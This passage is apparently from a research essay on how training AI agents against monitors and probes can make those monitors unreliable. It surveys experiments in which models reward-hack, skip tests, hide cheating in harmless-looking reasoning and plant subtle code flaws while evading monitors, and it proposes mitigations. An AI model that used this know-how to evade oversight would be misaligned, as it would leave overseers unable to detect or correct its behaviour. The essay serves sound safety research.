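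The individual figures are weak evidence because the researchers trained one model a few dozen times on one kind of task, and most averages include only runs in which the model cheated more than 10% of the time at some point. The researchers can't explain why a held-out monitor sometimes got worse than the one they trained against. Before the experiment, they couldn't have predicted whether training against a probe would help or harm a language-model monitor. They think a developer who trains against one kind of monitor and checks with the other will often be fine, but needs evidence for that particular pair of monitors.

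### How pressure reaches text that the monitor never reads

Feedback spillover means that training against one monitor changes what another monitor, kept out of training, can detect. The term comes from research on written reasoning. In *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) penalised models for what they wrote in their final answers and found that the models' reasoning changed too, although no penalty depended on it.

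They describe two routes, which are easiest to see in the gradient. If z is the reasoning, y is the answer and P(y) is the penalty on the answer, the penalty's part of the gradient is

E[P(y) × (∇log π(z) + ∇log π(y | z))]

The first term changes the reasoning. If innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking answers, training will reinforce that reasoning. The second term changes the answers, but the same weights produce the reasoning, so a habit learned in the answers can spread to the reasoning. A developer can block the first route by dropping the first term, and the second by using separate models for the reasoning and the answer.

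Drori and colleagues tested both remedies on three tasks, averaging ten runs for each result. In the first, Qwen3-8B had to submit an answer by calling a Python script, and could find the answer reliably only by reading the script. After they penalised answers that mentioned reading the script, the model still read it but mentioned doing so less often in its reasoning. Together, the two remedies removed this effect entirely and kept the reward high.

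In another task, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers were random, with a hint that gave the answer away. Penalizing the model for mentioning the hint in its answer made it mention the hint much less in its reasoning, though it still used the hint. In this task, each remedy kept the reasoning readable but lowered the reward, and with both together the reward was close to zero.

The remaining task, in which Qwen-14B factored the derivative of a polynomial, is weaker evidence. When the model was penalized for writing out the expanded derivative in its answer, the expanded derivative disappeared from its reasoning too. But the model may have switched to a method that doesn't need this step. When a reader raised this, the researchers agreed that the result shows a change in reasoning but not concealment.

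The safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that an earlier note on the same research, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025), covered only one task, and that the cheat was so easy it needed little or no reasoning. The later work answers the first objection but not really the second, because its models left out steps that they didn't have to write down. The researchers accept that reasoning may stay visible when a task can't be done without it.

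None of these experiments included a probe, but the second route could plausibly affect one because the same weights produce both the answers and the activations.

### Monitors that miss the same things

A held-out monitor is less useful after training if it misses the same cases as the monitor used in training, even if the two are equally accurate. Suppose an agent has 1,000 different ways of cheating, all equally common. Monitor A, used in training, and monitor B, held out of it, each miss 200. In the ideal case, training removes the 800 that A catches. If the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated, B still catches 160 of the remaining 200, or 80%. If B also misses 150 of those 200, it catches only 50, or 25%.

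In this example, B gives every cheat the same score as before, but training has left mostly cheats that B could never catch. B's recall before training was 80% in both cases, so the developer couldn't have used it to predict this problem. A better test is B's recall on the cheats that A misses, which the developer can measure before training starts.

The Aether researchers treat this as a separate problem from monitors getting worse together, and they measured only the second problem. They suggest that shared blind spots might help predict which monitors will get worse together. That seems plausible when the disguise is in the text. In Wong and colleagues' coding experiment, for instance, cheating answers came with more reassuring explanations when a judge read them, and such explanations could affect several monitors.

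Using a different layer or dataset may therefore not make a probe independent enough. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes an exchange about this between two safety researchers, Bronson Schoen and Neel Nanda. Schoen argues that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning, and then its activations if the reasoning is misleading. But if the developer trains on the activations and then sees no more bad behaviour, he argues, the model may just have learned to hide it there. Nanda replies that activations can be tested in more than one way. If linear probes fail, nonlinear ones may still work, and if a probe for one concept fails, a probe for another may still work.

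Nanda is right that one probe failing doesn't mean the others will, and earlier experiments support this, since fresh probes worked after training. But the main difficulty for those probes was that the activations had moved. If two probes both depend on the model writing in a guilty tone, the model can evade both by writing in a different tone.

### When a new threshold is enough

Resetting the threshold can make a held-out monitor usable again if the monitor's scores still separate cheats from honest answers. Suppose the scores for each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer always sets the threshold to flag 1% of honest answers.

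| Change during training | Average honest score | Average cheat score | d′ | Cheats caught, old threshold | Honest answers flagged, old threshold | Cheats caught, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 4 | 95% | 1% | 95% |
| Both scores fall | −1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 37% | Under 0.01% | 88% |
| Only cheats fall | 0 | 2 | 2 | 37% | 1% | 37% |
| Only honest answers rise | 2 | 4 | 2 | 95% | 37% | 37% |

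If scores fall for both cheats and honest answers, a new threshold recovers most of the lost detection. If they fall only for cheats, the threshold is already right, and lowering it would reduce missed cheats only by adding false alarms. In the last row, which resembles the run with the boasting model, recall at the old threshold is still 95%, but the monitor would flag over a third of the honest answers.

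In Aether's experiment, falls in the cheats' average scores were more strongly linked across monitors than falls in d′. If this holds more widely, held-out monitors will more often need a new threshold than a replacement. The researchers aren't sure how seriously to take this result.

A reset is also harder here than after an ordinary update, where stored harmless text is enough. Once the agent's text has changed, stored answers no longer resemble its work, so the developer needs new answers that someone has confirmed to be honest. Hidden tests can easily confirm this for programming exercises, but someone may have to investigate each case for an agent that negotiates contracts or manages servers.

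### How quickly can training ruin a monitor?

Joshua Clymer, another safety researcher, conjectures that a few gradient steps can do only limited damage to a detection tool, and that making it useless might take many hundreds. If so, a monitor that works well at the start may stay reliable, because it would still catch a small step towards misbehaviour, and the resulting penalty would increase the loss. Training would have to pass through this higher loss to reach behaviour that the monitor misses, and gradient descent tends to avoid doing that.

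The conjecture would explain why Aether's model rarely evaded the strong monitor. The few cheats that scored lower on that monitor often got 0.9 instead of 1. In these cases the weak monitor's scores tended to fall by at least as much as the strong monitor's. When the weak monitor's average score fell by 0.1, the general deception probe's fell by only about 0.01. If we can extrapolate from such small changes, a model that learned to evade the strong monitor might evade all six, but no run came close to doing so.

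Relying on this protection has at least two problems. First, the number of steps depends on the kind of training. In the experiments by Fel and colleagues, the original probe lost most of its accuracy within 50 updates when training used an attached score. Second, a monitor can get worse even if the model never misbehaves. In the run by Wong and colleagues where the model never took up cheating, penalties for false alarms alone roughly halved the share of stored cheats that the probe caught.

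Clymer (2025), in *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, makes a related guess that training against misbehaviour developers have caught will usually remove it. A few examples can be enough to change what a model tends to do, while becoming sneakier in general may require new abilities that take many training steps to learn. This hypothesis comes from a project proposal, and Clymer doesn't think existing experiments provide much evidence about it. Even if it is true, an agent that learns for months has time for the many training steps those abilities may require.

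### Why checking often can turn into training

The monitors that failed in Aether's experiment mostly got worse gradually, so a developer who checks a held-out monitor several times during training is more likely to notice the decline. But a developer who changes the training after each bad result, and keeps whatever scores better, is starting to optimise against that monitor. MacDermott acknowledges that real validation works partly like this, because people use earlier scores to choose what to try next. Reusing scores this way usually causes much less overfitting than direct training does.

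An essay on Redwood Research's blog, co-written by Westover and Khandelwal, argues that selecting too hard on a fixed set of alignment measures eventually lets misaligned models through. It compares this to a familiar problem in reinforcement learning. If the reward model is fixed, a language model trained on it for too long eventually exploits the reward model's flaws, for example by using high-scoring words such as "wedding" and "family", so researchers limit the number of training steps.

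This could happen to a continual learner even if its developer never changes the training in response to the monitor and only rejects bad versions. Suppose one release in 100 introduces a new kind of cheating. The held-out monitor catches it 90% of the time, and the developer then goes back to the previous version. One release in 1,000 therefore brings in cheating that the monitor misses. At Composer's pace of about 1,750 releases a year, the chance of at least one such release within a year is

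1 − 0.999^1750 ≈ 83%

The next check may well catch cheating that the monitor missed by chance. But if the monitor has a blind spot for that kind of cheating, later checks with the same monitor will miss it too, and the developer will keep building on that version of the agent.

A monitor that was kept out of training may also come to influence it by accident. Redwood Research warns that there are many ways developers can accidentally put pressure on properties they meant to keep for testing, and that their evaluations can then badly mislead them. When an agent learns while in use, a blocked action or a user's complaint can also create this pressure.

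A developer can check whether a held-out monitor has become less reliable by comparing the trained model with one trained without the pressure, as Aether did with its control runs. OpenAI made a similar comparison after its graders accidentally read the reasoning of GPT-5.4 Instant. It repeated the training and found no effect on its measure of how well the reasoning could be monitored. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so it could only observe that the measure stayed fairly constant during the affected stages.

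## Should interpretability signals ever be used in training?

An interpretability signal is any score based on how a model arrives at its answer, such as a probe's reading of the activations or a monitor's rating of the written reasoning. Training on such a signal can be reasonable if the developer has other ways to check the result. But the main arguments for doing so assume that the developer has chosen which monitor to stop relying on, and a signal that leaks into training can make a monitor unreliable without anyone having chosen to train on it.

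### The argument against

The case against such training has four steps:

1. Every detector of bad thoughts misses some of them.
2. Training a model to score well on a detector can make bad thoughts rarer, but it also favours bad thoughts that the detector can't read.
3. The score improves either way.
4. After training, the developer therefore can't use the score to tell which of these has happened.

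The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect very capable AI to kill everyone, writing that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned the argument into a rule that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on the method that produced it or on the tools for inspecting that method.

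The four steps are convincing, but they show only that training on the detector's signal makes the detector unreliable. A rule against ever doing so is justified only if the detector is also more useful for testing than for training. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), an essay by the LessWrong user williawa, accepts Yudkowsky's point but argues that some methods might fix many faults while reducing interpretability very little.

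The essay gives an example of 32 attempts at a task, 16 of which a good probe flags as cheating. If the probe is right about those 16 but misses one cheat among the other 16, cheating makes up 53% of attempts and the probe catches 94% of it. If training then removes only the kind of cheating the probe flags, cheating falls to 6% of attempts. That is a large improvement, but the probe can no longer measure it because it catches none of the cheating that remains.

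### What OpenAI found in 2025

An experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI prompted the Most Forbidden Technique post. They trained agents on realistic coding tasks, and the agents often cheated, for example by telling the test software to skip the tests. One agent found the solution by decompiling files that had been left around by accident. As thezvi recounts, a monitor that read the agents' written reasoning detected such cheating far more accurately than one that saw only their actions.

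The researchers then penalised an agent when the monitor flagged its reasoning. At first this helped, because the agent became more capable without cheating more than an agent trained without the penalty. With further training, it began to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept cheating. It still cheated less than the unpenalised agent, but the monitor didn't flag its remaining cheats.

OpenAI recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure on the reasoning of their leading models. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar norm that developers should not train written reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal.

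The result depends partly on what the monitor could read. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* credits Josh Levy with observing that the monitor in these training runs read the agent's reasoning but not its commands or code edits. OpenAI chose this setup to study pressure on the reasoning alone. The agent could therefore escape the penalty just by leaving its intentions out of its reasoning.

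The same essay describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 learned to plant security holes in code while evading monitors. When Anthropic trained it against a monitor that saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler holes. When it was trained against a monitor that also read its reasoning, the model used the reasoning to argue that the code was harmless. When it was trained against both at once, the model couldn't use its reasoning to do any better without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning.

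Kaufmann and colleagues, whom the essay also cites, found that training pressure on a model's written reasoning makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring when that pressure conflicts with the reward for results. OpenAI's coding tasks had this conflict, since the agent earned reward for cheats that passed the tests but lost reward for writing about them. A deployed agent faces a similar conflict when a shortcut pleases the customer but a monitor flags it.

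### Removing faults again and again

Another version of the argument is an analogy between training and natural selection. Each time a developer removes the faults a monitor detects, the ones it can't detect remain, much as repeated doses of an antibiotic can leave a resistant strain of bacteria.

Suppose an agent picks up ten new faults a month. The monitor catches eight, and the developer trains those away. After one month, two faults remain instead of ten. After two years, 48 remain, and the monitor detects none of them.

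More hidden faults accumulate if new faults develop from old ones, because a variant of a hidden fault will often be hidden too. If, from the second month on, each month's ten new faults are all variants of faults the monitor missed, and it catches only 30% of them, 163 hidden faults remain after two years.

This version of the argument applies best to continual learning because it depends on many rounds of training. If a developer trains on a detector once, at the end, and then freezes the model, the training removes the visible faults and the hidden ones can't develop further. The developer can also keep the version from before that training, whose faults are still visible, and study it for warning signs. An agent that keeps learning during deployment has no final round, and an old copy becomes less informative about the current agent every month.

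The comparison assumes that the monitor never improves, and it leaves out honest behaviour, which also survives the monitor.

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, raises a related difficulty in an exchange reported in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*. Suppose a developer keeps training a continual learner to have a good character, with a fixed judge scoring its answers. Byrnes expects strong training to teach the agent to fool the judge, and weak training to let it eventually drift so far that small corrections couldn't bring it back. The essay takes a more hopeful view, in which drift and regular correction could settle into a stable cycle, especially if the developer uses several very different judges. No experiment has run long enough to show which view is right.

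### Separating beliefs from desires

Byrnes nevertheless defends one form of training on internal signals in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Byrnes agrees that the straightforward version is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models, but thinks the human brain does something similar without the obvious failure. People feel distress when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside the brain's model of the world.

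Byrnes argues that rewards don't rewrite people's beliefs, for example by teaching them that all their friends are fine, because the brain updates beliefs and desires separately. Prediction errors change beliefs, while rewards change desires, which determine whether beliefs and plans seem good or bad. The reward therefore creates no direct pressure on the beliefs that trigger it. Language models don't separate the two kinds of update.

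Shortly after publishing the essay, Byrnes added an important correction. Suppose an agent already has two deceptive plans, and a probe detects only one of them. The brain-like design wouldn't create the undetected plan, but if the agent happens to try it, the reward will make it more common. A plan that only partly avoids the probe could also earn a partial reward and lead the agent towards one that avoids it better.

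So the design, like frozen-copy scoring, protects well against representation evasion but much less well against semantic evasion.

One commenter suggested separating a language model's desires from its beliefs with gradient routing, a technique that confines certain updates to chosen weights. They acknowledged that there may be no weights that hold desires but not beliefs, and that creating them might make the model less capable.

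### Nanda's case for research

Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defends research on using model internals in training, without claiming that developers should do this with their leading models. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Nanda points out that all training for good behaviour optimises some imperfect measure of it. Developers accept this for outputs but avoid it for written reasoning, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to rule it out for internals. Internals might also show things that are hard to judge from outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that someone was watching.

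The comparison with outputs isn't quite fair because, as Bronson Schoen pointed out, a developer who trains on activations has nothing deeper left to inspect.

A better argument is that gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution. A safeguard has to be extremely robust if a model can do well on a task only by getting around it, but if the model can also do well by behaving as intended, the safeguard only has to be harder to get around than the good behaviour is to learn. The experiments with probe-based rewards mostly support this, since the rewards worked when a good answer was easy to find.

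Nanda worries more about probes that developers refit during training, say every 100 steps, because refitting might produce models that no probe can easily read. One reader objected that if a new probe still works after a model's representations shift once, the next shift will probably be just as easy to track. Nanda replied that each refit adds to the pressure on the model to become harder to read. The evidence so far is mixed. Frequent refits led to a nonlinear code in a toy network, but language models stayed readable in short runs.

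Nanda also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as a final test, and doesn't trust any existing lie detector. If Nanda is right, developers have less to lose by training on a lie detector, but one that is too unreliable for testing a model may also be too unreliable for training it.

The disagreement is partly about who should bear the burden of proof. In the comments, Schoen predicts that developers will adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it leads to hiding, and considers this burden completely unreasonable. Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily demonstrate hiding, but would also have to show that the tool it breaks was important.

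Nanda doesn't expect leading companies to train on internals soon, because changing their training software would be painful. Another commenter estimated that the change would take a few days at most, and Nanda agreed that adding a probe score to the reward would be easier than other methods. Inconvenience is therefore a weak safeguard against that method, which is the one that most resembles a leak.

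### Goodfire's plan to choose what a model learns

Goodfire, the company behind several of the probe experiments, wants to go further and control what a model learns from each example. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) gives the example of texts that do basic maths in pirate-speak. A model trained on them gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants developers to be able to keep the maths skills and reject the pirate-speak.

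To see which lessons an example contains, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many directions, each with a label such as "pirate speech". For each direction, it computes roughly

contribution = average over tokens of (activation of the direction × (direction · gradient))

A large value means the example would substantially change how the model uses that direction. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns the same thing another way. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that don't oppose gradient descent, and reports that some allow this kind of selective learning, though so far mostly for fairly simple behaviours.

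Goodfire cites the hallucination experiment by Prasad and colleagues as evidence that training on a model's internals need not ruin them. The probes in that experiment still worked after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools in training and another to test the result. The training tools run constantly, so they need to use little compute. A test before release can use slower tools that take more compute, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations. Goodfire acknowledges that this is still hypothetical. The two sets of tools may share assumptions about how models store information, and the meaning of a model's components can drift during training.

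In *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a LessWrong discussion of the plan, one critic argues that choosing among components would help only if the developer knew and correctly understood all of them. Nobody does, so the training pressure would move into the parts that nobody understands.

Requiring complete understanding seems too strict for a short training run but much more reasonable for a long one. Suppose the labelled directions account for 90% of the change that teaches a model an unwanted behaviour, and a developer blocks that part of every update. If each update contributes equally, 10,000 updates would still teach the model as much of the behaviour as 1,000 unblocked updates. Blocking slows the learning, but an agent that never stops training may still learn the behaviour eventually.

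### Probes compared with written reasoning

If a developer does train on an internal signal, a probe is usually a less costly choice than written reasoning.

| Question | Probe | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer refit the monitor afterwards? | Often, if the activations still contain the information | Only if the text still contains the information |
| Can people read the signal directly? | No, activations are just numbers to them | Yes, so they lose a useful source of evidence |
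| Are there independent substitutes? | Probes for other layers and concepts, nonlinear probes and the reasoning itself | Other monitors of the reasoning share the same text, so the main substitutes are probes and tests of behaviour |

Nanda also notes that a model's written reasoning is easy to use and clearly useful, but researchers haven't yet shown that its internals are useful for much important monitoring beyond detecting misuse.

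However, pressure from a probe also affects the text an agent writes. If the agent learns to evade the probe by writing reassuring explanations, its reasoning may also become less informative to people. Even if the reasoning isn't trained directly, training on final answers can change it, as Drori and colleagues showed in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*.

Taken together, the experiments suggest that training on a probe is most defensible under four conditions:

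- The agent has a realistic honest way to earn the reward.
- No gradient passes through the probe into the agent.
- The penalty is large enough to make cheating unprofitable, and a KL penalty keeps the agent close to an honest reference model.
- At least one monitor with different blind spots stays out of training.

Continual learning makes all but the second of these conditions harder to meet. The developer doesn't choose the tasks, so some may have no honest solution. A penalty that outweighs the gains from cheating in one job may be too small in another. A fixed reference model limits how much the agent can learn. And if people act on a monitor's outputs, those outputs may, over months, become part of what the agent learns from.

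### When nobody decided to train on the monitor

Nearly all of this dispute is about whether to train on interpretability signals deliberately. A developer who chooses to train on a probe knows to distrust its later scores and can keep another monitor out of training. If a monitor's signal leaks into training by accident, the developer may keep trusting that monitor when it is no longer reliable.

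*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example that shows how large the mistake could be. A developer who trains on an easily fooled test knows that a passing model has only about a 10% chance of being aligned. If the same training happened through an unnoticed leak, the chance would still be about 10%, but the developer would believe it was 50%. Most leaks would be weaker than this, so the true chance would be between 10% and 50%.

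Forbidding the technique doesn't prevent such leaks. OpenAI had a policy against grading its models' reasoning but accidentally did so in several released models, and discovered this only when a new automated system checked its training. Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading more than once. According to Redwood Research, this seems to have happened with Claude Opus 4 because the company hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid it. Redwood Research guesses that a few hours of work would have revealed the later error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

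Zvi Mowshowitz recognises that pressure can be indirect, and counts any use of a monitor's information that affects any model as pressure. OpenAI's researchers had a similar worry about fixing only those flaws in training tasks that their monitor revealed. But a developer who took Mowshowitz's rule against such pressure literally could never act on a monitor's findings, which would make the monitor useless.

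Not all of the replies to the argument hold when interpretability signals leak into training rather than being used there deliberately. Byrnes's separation of beliefs and desires would still protect against leaks, because it depends on which parts of the system a reward can change, whatever anyone intended. Unfortunately, no current language model works that way. When signals leak through blocked actions and human reactions, at least no gradient passes through the probe.

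Nanda's point about the easiest route also holds when no one meant to train on the monitor. If honest work is easy and earns high reward, the agent will probably learn that first. But a developer who doesn't know that the monitor is affecting training has no reason to check whether honest work earns high reward.

Developers can only partly rely on other probes still working after an agent learns to evade one. A refitted probe could detect what the old one now misses, but someone has to suspect a problem and collect new examples. If the system blocks an action whenever any of several probes flags it, the agent can learn from all of their outputs at once, and the developer may have no independent probe left for comparison.

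Goodfire's division of interpretability tools into training tools and testing tools is the reply that depends most on knowing whether each tool's verdicts end up in training. Verdicts from compute-heavy tools are less likely to, because developers are unlikely to run those tools on every action of a busy agent. Verdicts from the lightweight probes that do run on every action are the most likely to leak into training, and a developer who never meant to train on these probes may still count them as testing tools.

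## How can a monitor be acted on without training the agent to evade it?

Acting on a monitor always changes what the agent experiences, but good design can greatly reduce what the agent learns from the change. The most promising approach is to stop dangerous actions immediately, keep the affected episodes out of training, and use the monitor's findings to fix whatever rewarded the bad behaviour. Researchers have tested parts of this approach in short experiments, but not the whole approach.

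A monitor's verdict protects people only if it has some effect, such as blocking a command, alerting a person or changing the model. When Anthropic tried out probes on real traffic without affecting users, for example, it learned how well they worked, but the probes couldn't stop any harm. Once a verdict has an effect, however, the agent can learn from that effect.

Protecting people and improving the agent require different information. The system needs a verdict on a specific command within seconds to stop it from doing harm. To improve the agent, the developer often only needs to know, for example, that it has been editing test files, and can learn this a week later. A design can therefore use fast, detailed verdicts for protection and let only slow, coarse findings affect learning.

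| Design | What it blocks | What still leaks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate storage for verdicts | Accidental copying of flags into rewards or data | Failed tasks and human reactions | Harder debugging |
| No learning from flagged or blocked episodes | Direct lessons from a block | The choice of episodes that remain | Lost training data |
| Flagged episodes train only a removable adapter | Rewards for avoiding flags | Unflagged cheats still train the part that stays | Some lost skill |
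| Detached score from a frozen copy | Rewards for changed activations | Rewards for text that scores low | A second model has to read every episode |
| Batches tested before release | Same-day learning from a flag | The test results | Slower learning |
| Limit on distance from a tested checkpoint | Large changes that build up slowly | Small changes that matter | Less room to learn |
| Readable, filtered notes | Notes about the monitor | Workarounds that look like ordinary advice | Lost useful notes |
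| Separate monitors for action and audit | Direct pressure on the audit monitors | Blind spots that the monitors share | More monitors to maintain |
| Rollback and a repaired training process | Rewards for a known loophole | The choice of loopholes to repair | Staff time and lost learning |

### Keeping verdicts out of the training data

The simplest precaution is to store the monitor's verdicts where the training software can't read them. This prevents a program from copying a flag into a reward or a dataset by accident. It has few drawbacks, although engineers lose information that could help them work out why a task failed.

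To test whether the separation works, the developer can take 1,000 logged episodes, reverse the stored verdicts and rerun the software that prepares the training data. If the output changes, the verdicts are leaking into it. Redwood Research suggested the same kind of check for written reasoning. This test only finds leaks in the software, though. If a task failed because the monitor blocked an action, the log already contains the failure, and reversing the verdict afterwards won't remove it.

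The developer has to decide whether the agent should learn from an episode that the monitor interrupted. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a learning algorithm that delays each update until the monitor has approved an output, and predicts that this would reduce capability only slightly. Rolling the agent back several actions instead of one would take more storage, because the developer would have to keep many snapshots of the agent and its memory.

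Dropping flagged episodes is still selection, because the bad episodes the monitor missed stay in the data. Suppose an agent succeeds in 100 episodes: 70 honestly, 20 by open cheating that the monitor flags, and 10 by disguised cheating that it misses. Dropping the flagged episodes leaves 80, and the share of disguised cheating rises from 10% to 12.5%.

A developer could weaken this selection by dropping whole tasks instead of single episodes. Suppose the 100 episodes are four attempts at each of 25 tasks, and all the cheating happened on ten tasks with a loophole. The monitor flags at least one attempt at nine of these ten, so the developer drops all 36 attempts at those nine, losing eight honest attempts along with the cheats. If the tenth task has two disguised cheats and two honest attempts, 2 of the remaining 64 episodes are cheats, or about 3%. Nobody seems to have tested this, and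 it wouldn't help with a loophole that the agent exploits only through disguised cheats.

The developer should also track how many episodes they drop, in case the agent learns to set off the monitor on hard tasks, as Composer did with invalid commands.

### Sending flagged episodes to a removable adapter

Developers can also let the agent learn from flagged episodes, but only in a part of the network that they later remove. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called GRAFT, which adds two adapters to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Unflagged episodes train both adapters, while flagged ones train only the second, which is deleted after training. The monitor never changes the reward, so a cheat that avoids the monitor gets no more reward than one that gets flagged.

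One of the researchers' small experiments shows the kind of evasion they wanted to avoid. A model earned 1 point for correctly answering questions such as "What color is a banana?" and, because of a flaw in the reward, another 0.1 for using words such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor flagged every such word except "indeed". When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" every time.

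A larger experiment used Qwen3-8B and a version of the Countdown number game in which the model wrote both a solution and the test for it. The model could cheat by writing a test that always passes, removing the rule against reusing numbers, or swapping in an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating. A penalty eliminated that kind, but the model then removed the rule in about 26% of attempts, so a developer who relied on the monitor might have concluded that the model was honest. With GRAFT, the model wrote tests that always passed in up to 38% of attempts during training, but it hardly cheated once the researchers removed the second adapter. In a version of the game where cheating was impossible, its success rate was then about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

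The undetected kinds of cheating never became common during GRAFT training, probably because the model already had an easy cheat and had little to gain from finding others. This doesn't explain the results of some small experiments, in which the model kept using undetected cheats during training, yet removing the adapter still greatly reduced those cheats. Ward and colleagues aren't sure why.

The method often produced less skilful models than a penalty did, partly because useful skills can end up in the adapter that the researchers delete. To counter this, they trained the first adapter by itself as well, ideally on tasks that offer no way to cheat. Without this extra training, performance fell to almost zero in two of six small experiments. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules, not probes, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which penalties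 fail.

A more basic problem with using GRAFT for an agent that learns on the job is that the model cheats freely during reinforcement learning, because it gathers its experience with both adapters switched on. Such cheating is acceptable in a simulation but not in a customer's codebase.

A version that learns from existing transcripts avoids this problem. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on transcripts of coding agents. Half of the transcripts contained cheating, but the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat. The trained model never cheated, while the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered transcripts each cheated on about 30% of tasks. Without that prompt, most methods led to little cheating, so the researchers couldn't tell which was best. A developer could apply this version to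 an agent's weekly logs, as long as the agent ran with only the first adapter. But the result comes from a single training run, and the researchers didn't repeat the cycle of training and removal, which a continual learner would have to do.

### If the score has to enter the reward

Some developers will want the monitor to influence the reward directly, because withholding episodes does not train the agent to avoid bad behaviour. In that case, it is safer to detach the score and compute it on a frozen copy of the model. In experiments by Fel and colleagues, this greatly reduced harmful answers and left the original probe largely reliable.

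Frozen-copy scoring takes extra computation because the copy has to process everything the agent writes. It also works less well for an agent that reads its own notes. The copy either sees the same notes, which may shift its activations, or misses context that explains an unusual but legitimate action. The agent still gets more reward for text that scores low, so the developer should not rely on the same probe to check the result.

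### Slower and smaller updates

Updating the agent in batches, and testing each batch before release as Cursor does, gives the developer time to notice a problem. If updates came weekly instead of every five hours, and the agent found a way around a monitor on Monday, training could not build the habit into its weights by that evening.

The delay can also leave a model learning from an older version's actions. Jackson and colleagues want each version of Composer to learn almost entirely from its own recent actions. They warn that learning from an older version's actions is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A developer who collects data for a week should therefore make a few large updates rather than many small ones, because each update leaves the data further out of date.

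Testing each batch doesn't stop changes from accumulating over many batches, so the developer also needs to limit the agent's total distance from a thoroughly tested version. A KL penalty with a fixed reference limits changes in the agent's outputs. The developer can also limit how far each weight moves, as in Liu and colleagues' method, which stores new knowledge in the gaps left by rounding.

A limit on the weights doesn't guarantee a limit on behaviour. Liu and colleagues took a failed update and moved every weight back inside its allowed range. The model still had a perplexity of about 2.1 million, compared with about 11 for a healthy model in the same study. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between. The developer therefore has to test how the updated agent behaves, even if its weights have barely moved.

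The limit also restricts how much the agent can learn. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the gaps could hold only about two to three times as much as the first update had stored. Rounding the weights again made more room, but the limit then applied to distance from the newly rounded version, so total distance from the original was no longer limited. Even with this step, an 8-billion-parameter model recalled 76% of the material in its first update but only 38% of the new material in its sixth. A developer who rounds the weights again should test the result as thoroughly as the original model.

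### Notes that people can read

If the agent keeps its lessons in plain text, people and programs can check what it has learned. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a filter can then examine what the agent kept, not just what it saw. The developer can also delete a bad lesson.

Filtering by content isn't enough, however. A filter would easily catch "The monitor blocks commands that read the password file" but would probably miss "Run the setup script first", which looks like ordinary advice even though, in the earlier example, it gave the agent the same passwords. It is safer to filter by origin and delete every note from a session in which the monitor blocked something. The agent then loses some useful lessons and may repeat honest mistakes.

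A block message that explains the reason for the block helps an honest agent correct itself, but it also gives away information about the monitor. Ending the session with a neutral message reveals less but annoys customers more. The developer could reserve detailed messages for rules that are meant to be public, such as "do not deploy on Fridays", and give no details when a deception probe raised the flag.

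### Repairing the cause

A developer can find out what made the bad behaviour in flagged episodes successful and change that, instead of penalising the episodes. Suppose an agent edits the tests that check its code, and the monitor catches 80% of these edits. A penalty applies only to the edits that were caught. Making the test files read-only removes the reward for every such edit, including those the monitor missed.

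Rolling back to an earlier version is useful if the agent has already learned to cheat, but rolling back without fixing the training tasks can select for cheating that the monitor misses. Suppose that 60% of training runs on the flawed tasks produce an agent that cheats openly, 10% produce one that hides its cheating from the monitor, and 30% produce an honest one. A developer who keeps rolling back and retraining until the monitor finds nothing will end up with a hidden cheat in one case out of four. Fixing the tasks first makes both kinds of cheating less likely.

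*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two large language models, describes using both repairs and penalties. During training, the developers regularly checked the agents' transcripts for reward hacking and used what they found to fix the training tasks and restrict the agents' access. A grading program also set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training. This is encouraging, but the figure excludes unconfirmed hacks, and the zero rewards could have taught the models to hack in ways that are harder to confirm.

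Repairs take staff time, and a developer can't repair every customer's computer. They also leave some pressure to evade the monitor, since developers repair only the loopholes they notice. Developers therefore need to audit the agent with held-out monitors, which they don't use to block actions or choose repairs.

These audit monitors have to differ substantially from the monitor being acted on. When Wong and colleagues trained models against one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy on the models' answers fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in the training fell by 30–34%. An audit that uses a different kind of evidence, such as hidden tests or a person's investigation of randomly chosen tasks, is less likely to fail in the same way.

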